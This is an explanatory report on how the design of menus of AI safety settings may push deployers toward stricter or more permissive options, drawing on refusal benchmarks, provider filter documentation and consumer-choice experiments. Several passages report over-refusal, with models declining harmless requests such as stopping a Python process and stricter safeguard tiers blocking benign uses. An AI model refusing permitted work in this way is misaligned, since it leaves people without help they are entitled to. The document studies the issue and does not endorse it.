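# How menu design affects the choice between safer and more permissive AI settings

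## What is a menu of safety settings, and what is a menu effect?

Companies that provide AI models let customers decide, within limits, how cautious the models are. A customer may choose a model, raise or lower a content filter, or decide which actions an AI agent can take without asking first. Each of these is a safety setting, an option that moves an AI system along the tradeoff between helpfulness (how fully it does what people ask) and harmlessness (how reliably it avoids causing or assisting harm). The menu is the set of options the customer sees, along with their order, their labels and any preselected option.

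Psychologists and marketing researchers have long known that choices depend partly on the menu. Adding a third option can change how people split between the first two, even if few people want the third. A menu effect is a change in what people choose that is caused by the menu rather than by the options they compare. If such effects apply to AI safety settings, a provider could make its products safer or less safe in practice by changing the menu, without altering any model.

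### Why helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse harmful requests, but this training tends to make them refuse some harmless ones too. As a model learns to reject more of the toxic requests, it may also start rejecting others that use the same words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, recorded the older model Llama-2 declining to help harm "any living being, including a Python process."

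This failure is called over-refusal. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) define it in *OR-Bench* as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. In one of their examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test that gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 permitted requests on related subjects, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Each request runs ten times. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.60% of the malicious requests and completed 97.33% of the permitted ones, while Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% and completed 91.55%. On this test, the newer model gained about 16 percentage points of harmlessness and lost about 6 of helpfulness. The trade-off differs between models. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, refused 90.25%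 of the malicious requests and completed 99.64% of the permitted ones.

The conflict shows up more clearly in some sets of models than in others. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts usually rejected more safe ones too (rank correlation 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers to toxic prompts. A strict tradeoff would have produced a strongly negative correlation.

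The samples probably explain part of this disagreement. Cui and colleagues included commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and built their hard set of safe prompts from ones that several leading models had refused. Measurement error may explain some of the rest. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges to classify answers. The judges agreed closely about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.356), and noise in a measure tends to weaken its correlations with other measures.

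A menu can present a tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness even if models in general do not. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of safe prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%. A provider with all three models could drop Llama-3-8B, since Qwen-2.5-7B is better on both measures. Users would then choose between Qwen, which is more harmless, and DeepSeek, which refuses fewer safe prompts. Whenever a provider removes every option that another option beats on both measures, users can get more harmlessness only by giving up some helpfulness.

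### Deployers and users

Either a deployer or a user may choose from the menu. A deployer is a business or developer that builds a product on an AI model and sets its options for others, while a user sets the options for their own use.

A deployer's choices can matter as much as the choice of model. One common tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 in extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 63% of the time with no system prompt and 90% of the time with the prompt from Anthropic's own chat product. On single messages in the same area, the prompt raised the rate of harmless responses from 98.80% to 99.82%. Refusals of benign messages rose from 0.15% to 0.45%, a small enough increase that the margins of error just overlap. A deployer who uses the model without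 such a prompt has in effect chosen a more permissive setting, perhaps without realizing it.

Providers decide part of the tradeoff between safety and permissiveness before any deployer sees a menu. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair acknowledges that the stricter level blocks some benign uses.

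*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, notes that most commercial chat interfaces offer only a "regenerate" or "retry" button, which produces another answer without letting the user choose its direction. The study proposes controls that would let users decide how much a model should prioritize safety over opportunity.

Whether a user or a deployer makes the choice matters for menu effects because the choice affects different people. A user who picks a setting that refuses too much sees the refusals and can change it. A deployer chooses for people who may never see the menu, and a single selection can govern every conversation in a product.

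### Three variants and three effects

The effects are easier to define with three hypothetical variants of one model. In this example, helpfulness is the percentage of legitimate requests that a variant completes, and harmlessness is the percentage of harmful requests that it refuses.

| Variant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 100 |
| Balanced | 75 | 85 |
| Open | 90 | 70 |

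Each step down the table trades 15 points of harmlessness for 15 points of helpfulness. The best variant for a deployer depends on its traffic and on how bad the harms are. If a product receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, moving from Balanced to Open completes 1,485 more legitimate requests and assists with 15 more harmful ones. Open is the better choice unless the damage from one harmful answer outweighs the benefit of 99 completed requests. Few deployers know how the two compare for their own product, and a menu seems most likely to sway people who are unsure what they want.

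The **compromise effect** occurs when an option gains share relative to a rival because a new option makes it the middle one. Suppose a menu holds only Balanced and Open, so that Balanced is the cautious end of the range. If the provider adds Strict, Balanced becomes the middle, and some people who would have chosen Open may choose Balanced as the moderate option. Adding a variant more permissive than Open would put Open in the middle instead, so the direction of the effect depends on which extreme the provider adds. Marketing researchers also call this extremeness aversion. According to *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), a study of how people react to competing AI plans, researchers agree that the effect emerges in difficult tradeoffs, which gives some reason to look for it in safety settings.

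The **decoy effect** occurs when an option (the target) gains share because the provider adds a decoy that is worse than the target on every attribute, but not worse on every attribute than the rival option (the competitor). *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of cognitive biases in language models, describes the standard test, in which one group chooses between two comparable options and another group chooses among the same two plus a decoy. For example, a provider that offers Balanced and Open could add Patchy, a variant that scores 70 on helpfulness and 80 on harmlessness. Balanced beats Patchy on both scores, while Open is more helpful than Patchy but less harmless. Patchy is therefore easy to compare with Balanced but hard to compare with Open. If the effect occurs, Balanced gains share.

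A menu can contain a decoy that nobody designed. Al Hasan and Biswas tested Airavata-7B, which refused 40.70% of safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B did better on both measures, while DeepSeek-R1-7B did better only on refusals of safe prompts. A model picker that listed these three would have the structure of a decoy menu, with Airavata-7B as the decoy and Llama-3-8B as the target.

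**The default effect.** *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines a default as a course of action set in advance that applies when people state no preference. The default effect is the extra share of users that an option gets from being the default. Researchers can measure it by keeping the menu the same and changing which option is preselected. If 45% of users end up on Strict when Strict is the default and 20% when Open is, the default accounts for 25 percentage points. That difference includes both people who looked at the menu and were content with the default and people who never opened it.

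### Measuring a change in shares

A menu effect is easy to misread because any new option that people choose draws them away from the existing options. Suppose 100 people choose between Balanced and Open and split 50 to 50. The provider then adds Strict, and 20 of the 100 choose it. The table shows four ways the other 80 might split.

| Outcome | Strict | Balanced | Open | Balanced's share relative to Open |
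|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Strict is on the menu | – | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Proportional loss | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Strict draws only on Balanced | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| Compromise effect | 20 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Stronger compromise effect | 20 | 55 | 25 | 68.75% |

An option's absolute share is the percentage of all choosers who take it. Its relative share is the percentage who take it among those who take either it or one other specified option. In the "Compromise effect" row, Balanced has an absolute share of 50% and a share relative to Open of 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Its share relative to Open has risen considerably, although its absolute share is unchanged.

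Proportional loss is the usual baseline, and it follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For shares, this principle means that the ratio between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. Balanced and Open began with equal shares, so they should stay equal, at 40 each, and a split of 50 to 30 violates the principle.

It does not break regularity, the weaker requirement that adding an option can never raise the absolute share of an existing one. Anyone who picks Balanced from three options because they like it best must also like it best out of any two that include it, so adding Strict can take people away from Balanced but cannot bring new ones. Only the last row of the table, where Balanced rises from 50 to 55, is impossible for a population with fixed tastes.

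Fixed tastes could produce the 50/30/20 result only if 20 people ranked Strict first, Open second and Balanced last, preferring either extreme to the middle. That ranking would be odd because Strict is closer to Balanced than to Open. People with steady views about caution who want Strict should mostly have chosen Balanced before Strict was added, as in the row where Strict draws only on Balanced. More plausibly, the menu changed some minds. Because Strict should draw mostly on Balanced, a modest compromise effect could be present even if Balanced gets exactly the 40 that proportional loss predicts.

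Regularity is easier to break with a decoy than with a genuine alternative, because fewer people choose the decoy. If 20% of people choose Strict, more than 62.5% of those choosing between Balanced and Open must pick Balanced for its share of all choosers to exceed 50%. If only 2% choose Patchy, just over 51% is enough. A decoy study can therefore find a violation of regularity where a compromise study with an effect several times larger cannot.

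Some studies report only a middle-option share, the absolute share of the middle option on a single menu, with no smaller menu for comparison. This is weak evidence of a compromise effect, because the middle option can have more than a third of a three-option menu without any menu effect. Under proportional loss, for example, Balanced has 40%. The first hypothesis in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* is about a middle-option share. It predicts that people will prefer a plan with advertising to both a limited free plan and a premium plan without advertising. People could prefer that plan because they like what it offers, rather than because it is the middle option.

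### How close the available evidence comes

No published experiment seems to have offered people a menu of model variants ranging from harmless to helpful, changed the menu and counted the choices. A second, brief search also found none, though it could have missed one. Of the closest studies, the one on AI plans concerns price and advertising rather than harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) concerns safety, and its participants interacted with four chatbots and rated them on seven-point scales. But the experiment varied how the chatbots refused, not which options were on offer.

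The case has to rest on indirect evidence, which falls into five groups, ranked here from nearest to furthest.

| Evidence | What it has in common with a safety menu | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real AI settings | The options and the people choosing are the real ones | Menus often change along with the product, so their own influence is hard to isolate |
| 2. AI subscriptions | Similar products and customers | People weigh price and features, not harm |
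| 3. Security and privacy choices | People give up convenience for protection | The harm falls mostly on the chooser |
| 4. Ethical choices | Other people may be hurt | The dilemmas are often hypothetical |
| 5. Consumer goods | The menus have the same structure | Little or no harm is at stake |

Security and privacy come before ethical dilemmas because a person setting up a password or answering a privacy banner is using real software and will be affected by the result. The reverse order could also be reasonable for deployers, because their choices expose other people to harm.

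The table ranks evidence by how closely it resembles the choice of AI settings, not by quality. Experiments with consumer goods can assign menus at random and change one feature at a time, which is the surest way to establish that an effect exists and when it disappears. Records of real AI settings show what people did, but seldom what they would have done with a different menu. Still, a percentage from the bottom of the table is weak evidence of how many deployers would move from Open to Balanced, even if it came from a good experiment.

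## What safety choices do AI providers offer, and what do they preselect?

Safety settings take several forms, from the model picker in ChatGPT to the permission modes of coding agents such as Claude Code. The most explicit are content filters, which are separate programs that rate prompts and responses and block those that reach a threshold. The deployer can usually adjust this threshold. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, filters stop harmful output but do not directly influence the model's behavior. A cautious model can therefore still refuse a request after the deployer turns the filter off.

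### Google's filters

Developers use Google's Gemini models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to this API, describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the filters). The guide is undated, but its sample code refers to a May 2026 version of the API.

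Deployers using Google's Gemini API can choose one of four thresholds for each category. "Block most" stops content with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" stops medium and high, and "Block few" stops only high. The fourth, Off, is the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models because, Google says, they are safe enough for most uses without extra filters. Even at this setting, the API blocks what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children.

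Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, an undated guide for its app-building platform Firebase, describes in more detail this safety floor, the minimum protection that no setting can switch off. The floor includes protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and a filter for sensitive personal data such as financial account numbers.

The Firebase guide also lists a fifth threshold, "Block none". Both Block none and Off let all content through, but only Block none returns a safety rating with each response, which the deployer can use for its own moderation. On this description, Off has no advantage over Block none, so the menu is structured much like a decoy menu. The extra option also changes which threshold is in the middle, from Block some among the three active filters to Block few among all five options.

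Google's defaults used to be stricter. Its *Safety settings* guide for PaLM, an earlier family of models, covers six categories: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous content. By default, the PaLM filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. The guide's list of thresholds gives a stricter default for derogatory and toxic content, which the filters also blocked at low probability. Gemini documentation from the time of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows an intermediate stage, when the default for most categories was Block none for newer stable models and still Block some for other models.

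In both the PaLM guide and the current Gemini guide, Google tells developers that the default safety settings suit most uses and that they should adjust them only if their application consistently requires it. A deployer who followed this advice while upgrading from PaLM to Gemini 2.5 would have gone from an active filter to none without choosing to. The product may not have become less safe, because a newer model may refuse more harmful requests by itself, but the guides contain no figures that would let a deployer check this.

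The thresholds are also easy to misread because they are based on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it would be. In Google's example, the filter might give "The robot punched me" a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. The "Block few" setting therefore blocks the content that the filter rates most likely to be unsafe, which may not be the most harmful. Firebase's guide, however, describes thresholds that can apply to either probability or severity.

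To choose sensibly between Block few and Block some, a deployer needs to know how many more harmful responses the stricter level would stop and how many more legitimate ones it would block by mistake. Google publishes neither number and tells developers to test for themselves. Block none makes this fairly easy. A deployer could record the ratings for a sample of real traffic, count how many responses each threshold would have blocked, and read some of them to see which blocks would have been mistakes. Off provides no ratings to count, and with an active filter the API does not return the blocked responses.

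### Microsoft's filters

Microsoft's Foundry service hosts models from several developers and turns content filters on by default. According to an undated Microsoft guide to the older "classic" version of the Foundry portal, the default threshold for text models is medium severity in four categories: hate and fairness, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The filters check both prompts and responses. The threshold for OpenAI's image generators is low, so milder content is also blocked. By default, Foundry also screens prompts for jailbreaks and the output of text models for protected text and code. Deployers can configure the filters separately for each deployment.

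The default filters do not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images, the filters check only the text, so a harmful image could pass through.

A deployer who changes nothing gets an active filter on Foundry and no adjustable filter on the Gemini API. Comparing the two services would not isolate the effect of this default, because they also differ in their models and probably in their customers. On Microsoft's scale, "medium" refers to the severity of the content, while on the Gemini API's it refers to the probability that the content is unsafe, so a deployer who carries a setting over from one service to the other cannot expect the same protection.

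### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

Deployers can change some of a model's behavior as well as its filters. AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules separate fixed limits from defaults that customers can override.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that developers and users can change. The revision also kept the underlying hierarchy, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI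 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

OpenAI (2025) set out that hierarchy in the previous year's version. Each rule has a level of authority, and only OpenAI can set rules at the two highest levels, root and system. Root rules apply everywhere and are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks. System rules can vary by product or by group of users, such as an age group. Developers' instructions come next, followed by users' requests. If a developer tells the model to discuss only cooking and a user asks about politics, the model follows the developer's instruction.

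The defaults differ in how easily people can change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives objectivity as an example of a user-level default, which the model should drop only if someone explicitly asks. People can override guidelines, the lowest level, implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI can also move rules between levels. The October 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. The rule covers matters such as avoiding irreversible actions when an agent carries out a task. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an assessment by the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

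Defaults of this kind do not come with a visible menu of levels. To change one, the deployer has to know that it exists, decide that it is wrong for the product and write an instruction. The compromise and decoy effects depend on comparing options side by side, so they should have little influence here. The default effect may well be stronger than it is with a visible menu, because people cannot choose an alternative they have not thought of.

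OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects the market to discipline them, arguing that developers who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This is plausible for over-refusal, which users notice and dislike. It is less convincing for overly permissive settings, because the people harmed may not be customers and so could not take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic makes a similar division but leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how Claude models should behave. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains what the model should consider, and adds "hard constraints" on things it should never do, such as giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic uses hard constraints only for some especially high-stakes behaviors. It acknowledges that fixed rules can make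 a model more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

Deployers, whom Anthropic calls operators, can adjust much of the rest. *Claude's New Constitution*, a secondhand account in a blog post for engineers, lists tone, response length, limits on subject matter and, on suitable platforms, the handling of explicit content as adjustable. Relying on the model's judgment may make it harder for a deployer to predict whether the model will accept a particular instruction. The choice of model also matters, because the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it.

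Deployers also cannot rely fully on the published rules, since both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the rules describe.

### The interface as an unlabelled setting

The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the API and the public website for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for ChatGPT running GPT-5. They wrote 100 statements on sensitive subjects, divided equally among religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as violence and drugs. Some were ordinary questions ("What happened in Tiananmen Square?"), while others expressed hatred or asked for help with a crime. During one week in October 2025, they submitted every statement to both models through both interfaces, producing 400 responses.

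Two of the researchers together compared the paired responses and judged whether each was moderated, meaning that the model or a filter had held back or softened the answer. The AI models GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparisons. A smaller program, a DeBERTa classifier, labelled each response separately. The table shows the percentage of responses that each evaluator considered moderated.

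| Evaluator | Gemini API | Gemini website | ChatGPT API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 55 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 84 | 69 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 81 | 13 | 86 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 89 | 78 | 26 | 86 |

The website is more restrictive in seven of the eight comparisons, which is the study's main conclusion. The exception is the classifier's result for Gemini. The size of the gap is very uncertain. For ChatGPT, it is 2 percentage points in the researchers' assessment and 73 in Claude Haiku's.

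In their headline figures, Lipphardt and colleagues report that website responses were moderated 18% of the time for both models, against 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. Unlike the rates in this table, these figures show how often GPT-4o judged one response in a pair to be *more* moderated than the other. For Gemini, it judged the website stricter on 18 statements, the API stricter on 9 and the two equal on the other 73. If the interfaces were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. The researchers' own ratings for Gemini split 6 to 4, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

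The evaluators did not agree on what counts as moderation. Many of their sharpest disagreements were about responses that gave real information along with warnings, which one evaluator might call moderated and another responsible. The study also had no harmless statements for comparison, so it cannot show whether the websites refuse more legitimate requests.

Response length, a more objective measure, clearly differed between the interfaces. Gemini's responses were on average 34% longer through its API than on its website, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer on its website than through its API. The interfaces evidently do not deliver the same product, even if they differ less in moderation than some of the evaluators suggest.

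The researchers could not see what caused the differences. The system prompt that a provider writes for its own chat product likely contributed, since developers using the API do not automatically get it. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 showed that such a prompt can make a large difference. Adjustable filters probably explain little of the moderation on Gemini's API, because the researchers left the safety settings at their default, which is Off for that model.

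Neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed that moderation differed between interfaces, according to Lipphardt and colleagues. A business that tries a model on the public website, likes how it handles sensitive questions, and then builds a product on the API may be moving to a more permissive setting that isn't listed on any menu.

### How the settings compare

"Cost" in the table's last column means figures for how many harmful responses a level prevents and how many legitimate ones it blocks.

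| Setting | Who chooses | Levels | Default | Safety floor | Cost of each level shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API filters | Deployer | 4 per category (5 in Firebase) | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Core harms, such as content that endangers children | No |
| Microsoft Foundry filters (classic) | Deployer | At least 2 (low and medium severity) | Medium for text, low for OpenAI's image generators | None stated in the guide to defaults | No |
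| OpenAI's Model Spec | Deployer and user, through instructions | No list of levels | The behavior that the Spec describes | Root and system rules | No levels to compare |
| Anthropic's constitution | Deployer and user, through instructions | No list of levels | The model's judgment, guided by the constitution | Hard constraints | No levels to compare |
| Website or API | User or deployer, often without realizing it | 2 | None | The provider's fixed protections | No |

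## Does adding an extreme option push people to the middle?

In most experiments, adding an extreme option to a menu raises the share of its neighbor relative to the option at the opposite end. This is called the compromise effect. Its size varies a great deal, and nearly all the evidence comes from consumer goods. The effect could influence what deployers choose in Google's filter menus, where the level in the middle depends on which other levels the menu includes.

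### The original experiments

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the effect and tested it on 372 students in marketing courses. Each student chose among three calculators that differed in their number of functions and their chance of needing repair within two years. Simonson varied the menus so that the same calculator was in the middle of one and at the end of another. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair got 48% of choices as the middle option and 26% as an extreme. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Eight of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level and a ninth at the 10% level.

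These figures somewhat overstate the effect because the other options changed too. When the 16-function calculator was in the middle, one alternative was an 8-function model that only 5% of students chose. Among students who chose either the 16-function calculator or the 24-function one, which was on both menus, the 16-function calculator's share rose from 37% to 51%.

A cleaner test adds one option and leaves the others unchanged. Simonson and Tversky (1992) ran such a test in *Choice in Context*, showing people pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a store catalog.

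| Camera | Price | Share on two-camera menu (106 people) | Share on three-camera menu (115 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

If the most expensive camera had drawn proportionally from the two cheaper ones, each would have kept about 39.5%. But among people who chose either the X-370 or the 3000i, the share choosing the 3000i rose from 50% to 72%. The 3000i's share of all choices also rose by 7 points, but with samples this small, that increase could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a compromise effect but weak evidence against regularity.

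*Extending Compromise Models* describes a rival explanation, in which people learn from the menu what other customers want and where they themselves fit in. Simonson and Tversky tested a simpler version of this idea by showing participants five cameras, including these three, before they saw either menu. The effect appeared again, so it did not depend on participants learning from the larger menu what was on the market.

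An extreme option can affect choices even when it is unavailable. Simonson offered a choice between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% chance. The 12-hour battery got 66% of choices when the menu also listed an out-of-stock 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion. It got only 40% when the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk. If this carries over to software, a safety level that is shown but locked, for example because it needs a more expensive contract, could influence people who cannot select it.

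### Avoiding criticism

Simonson proposes that people who cannot decide which attribute matters more look for a reason to choose one of the options. They can justify the middle option because it offers some of both attributes. If he is right, the effect should be stronger when people expect to defend their choices.

The evidence that expecting to be evaluated strengthens the compromise effect is mixed. Simonson told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. In a pilot with 147 students, expecting evaluation strengthened the effect. In the main study, it added only 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Simonson suggests that the instructions may have been less convincing at two of the three universities.

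He then asked another 100 students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They thought the middle option was less likely to attract criticism, but not that it was easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. The middle option seems to appeal to people because it is hard to criticize, even if there is no strong argument for it.

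Deployers often have to answer to managers, customers or regulators, so this motive could matter for safety settings. But it might not always favor the middle. After a harmful incident, critics may ask why the deployer did not choose the strictest level, and a deployer who expects that question has a reason to choose that level.

Simonson also had 21 graduate students think aloud as they chose. Of the transcripts that ended with the middle option, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of the others. Students who chose the middle were also more likely to say the decision was difficult. This suggests that they had compared the options and still had no clear favorite, rather than using the middle as a shortcut.

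### Loss aversion

Simonson and Tversky instead explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They propose that people treat an option's disadvantages relative to the other options as losses. A middle option has only small disadvantages relative to its neighbors, while each extreme has a large one relative to the other extreme.

The three hypothetical variants show how this could work: Strict (60 on helpfulness, 100 on harmlessness), Balanced (75 and 85) and Open (90 and 70). Suppose people compare each variant with every other one on the menu, count each point of disadvantage double, and add up the results. The factor of two is only for illustration.

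When the menu has only Balanced and Open, Balanced is 15 points better on harmlessness and 15 points worse on helpfulness. Disadvantages count double, so its score is 15 − (2 × 15) = −15. The reverse is true of Open, so it also scores −15 and the two are tied.

The table shows the scores after the provider adds Strict.

| Variant | Against Strict | Against Balanced | Against Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
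| Strict | – | −15 | −30 | −45 |
| Balanced | −15 | – | −15 | −30 |
| Open | −30 | −15 | – | −45 |

Balanced now leads Open by 15 points, although neither variant has changed. The lead comes entirely from the extra weight people give to disadvantages. If people counted advantages and disadvantages equally, every score would be zero and adding Strict would make no difference.

The calculation also implies that the new option's distance from the others does not matter. If the provider replaced Strict with a variant that scored 70 on helpfulness and 90 on harmlessness, Balanced would total −20 and Open −35, so Balanced would still lead by 15. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, found no influence of distance in 83 comparisons from 13 studies. A provider may therefore not need an absurdly strict level to make the next one look moderate.

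### Effects that work in one direction

Adding an extreme option sometimes helps the middle option when it is added at one end of the menu but not at the other. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization and found it mostly when people traded quality against price. In one experiment, people chose among a $39.99 Emerson cassette player, a $64.99 Sony and a $149.99 Sony. Adding the expensive Sony raised the cheaper Sony's share relative to the Emerson from 55% to 84%. Adding the Emerson raised the cheaper Sony's share relative to the expensive one from 40% to 53%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

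Simonson and Tversky speculate that people dislike getting the lowest quality on the menu more than paying the highest price, possibly because quality is the goal of the purchase and price is only a means to it.

A similar imbalance could occur between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a deployer counts disadvantages in helpfulness twice and disadvantages in harmlessness once. Open then leads Balanced by 15 points when they are the only two options, and adding Strict leaves that lead unchanged. If the menu starts with Strict and Balanced instead, Balanced leads by 15, and adding Open increases the lead to 30. Adding an extreme option therefore makes the option at the opposite end less attractive to this deployer only when the new option is permissive.

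Many businesses probably see helpfulness as the goal, since they buy a model to get work done. A provider that added a very strict level to draw these customers away from Open might not succeed. The prediction reverses for deployers who care most about harmlessness, such as the makers of an app for children.

### How large the effect is

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations. People chose middle options significantly more often than other options, but the strength of the effect varied by up to three times its average size, depending on the design of the experiment.

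The table lists the features that made a difference. The last column is an inference about safety settings, which the meta-analysis did not cover.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect on the pull to the middle | Likely position of safety settings |
|---|---|---|
| Options trade price against quality | Weaker | Seldom applies to filter levels, but often to a choice of model |
| Attributes are not numeric | Stronger | Applies to levels such as "Block some" |
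| Options differ on more attributes | Stronger | Applies more to models than to filters |
| Product is useful rather than enjoyable | Stronger | Applies to most business products |
| New option extends the high-quality end | Stronger | Depends on whether the chooser thinks of quality as helpfulness or harmlessness |
| Product is not durable | Weaker | Unclear |
| Experimenters compare a pair with a set of three | Weaker | Depends on the test, not on the product |

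This evidence suggests that adding an extreme option should push people to the middle more strongly than average when a menu describes safety levels in words and offers them at the same price. Google's filter thresholds fit this description fairly well, since their labels use words rather than figures. The effect should be weaker in a model picker where the more capable models also cost more.

This prediction is tentative. The features were not assigned at random across the 142 observations, so experiments with verbal attributes may have differed from the rest in other ways. The meta-analysis also does not show that the influences simply add up when several are present.

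According to the 2016 meta-analysis, the measured size of the effect can differ greatly depending on whether a study uses absolute shares, relative shares or middle-option shares. The choice of measure can even change whether a given feature appears to strengthen or weaken the effect.

The use of students in these experiments is less of a problem than it might seem, because Neumann and colleagues' earlier analysis found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants. That finding does not establish how professionals would choose for their own companies, since few of the experiments involved such decisions.

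### Larger menus

Most of these experiments used two or three options, but safety menus can be longer. In *Seemingly More Extreme*, a set of nine studies with 9,671 participants, Sharif and colleagues found that people offered more options chose objectively more extreme ones.

This happens because a large menu tends to have several options near each end. An option that would be the only extreme on a short menu has others near it on a large one, so people see it as less extreme. The result held for both real and hypothetical choices, though some combinations of options weakened it.

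Adding options can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how many there are already. A third level may draw people toward the middle, while several more may make the levels near the ends look normal. Google's Firebase menu has two settings, Off and Block none, that let all adjustable content through. A deployer who would hesitate to choose the only unfiltered option might be more comfortable choosing one of two. Nobody seems to have tested this with content filters.

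### Options with equal scores

People do not always see the middle option on a menu as the compromise. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, studied options rated on two attributes using the same scale. He proposed that people would see an option with equal ratings, such as 60 and 60, as the moderate one wherever it was on the menu.

In his first experiment, 360 students chose among cordless phones with ratings out of 100, wines with up to five stars, and sunscreens with partly filled circles. The option whose ratings were equal to each other got between 57% and 60% of choices wherever it appeared on the menu. The middle option got 21% when the option with equal ratings was at one end of a three-option menu, and 44% when no option had equal ratings.

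This matters for any provider that shows customers scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a menu has a variant that scores 80 on both, Open at 90 for helpfulness and 70 for harmlessness, and an even more permissive variant at 100 and 60. Open is in the middle, but Chernev's results suggest that most people would choose the variant that scores 80 on both.

Equal scores are weak evidence that a variant is a sensible compromise, because the scores depend on the test. If a provider used a harder set of harmful requests that lowered every variant's harmlessness score by 10 points, Balanced would score 75 on both measures. If the requests lowered harmlessness by 40 points, Strict would score 60 on both. The models would be the same, but a different one would look moderate in each case. Purely verbal labels avoid this problem but give the deployer less information.

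### A recent experiment that found no effect

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected people's choices to test how well language models could imitate each person. In one part of the study, 501 Americans made hypothetical choices among printers, televisions and telephone plans. The options were new, and participants saw a pair on one occasion and a set of three, designed to produce a compromise effect, on another. Participants showed no significant compromise effect (p = 0.38).

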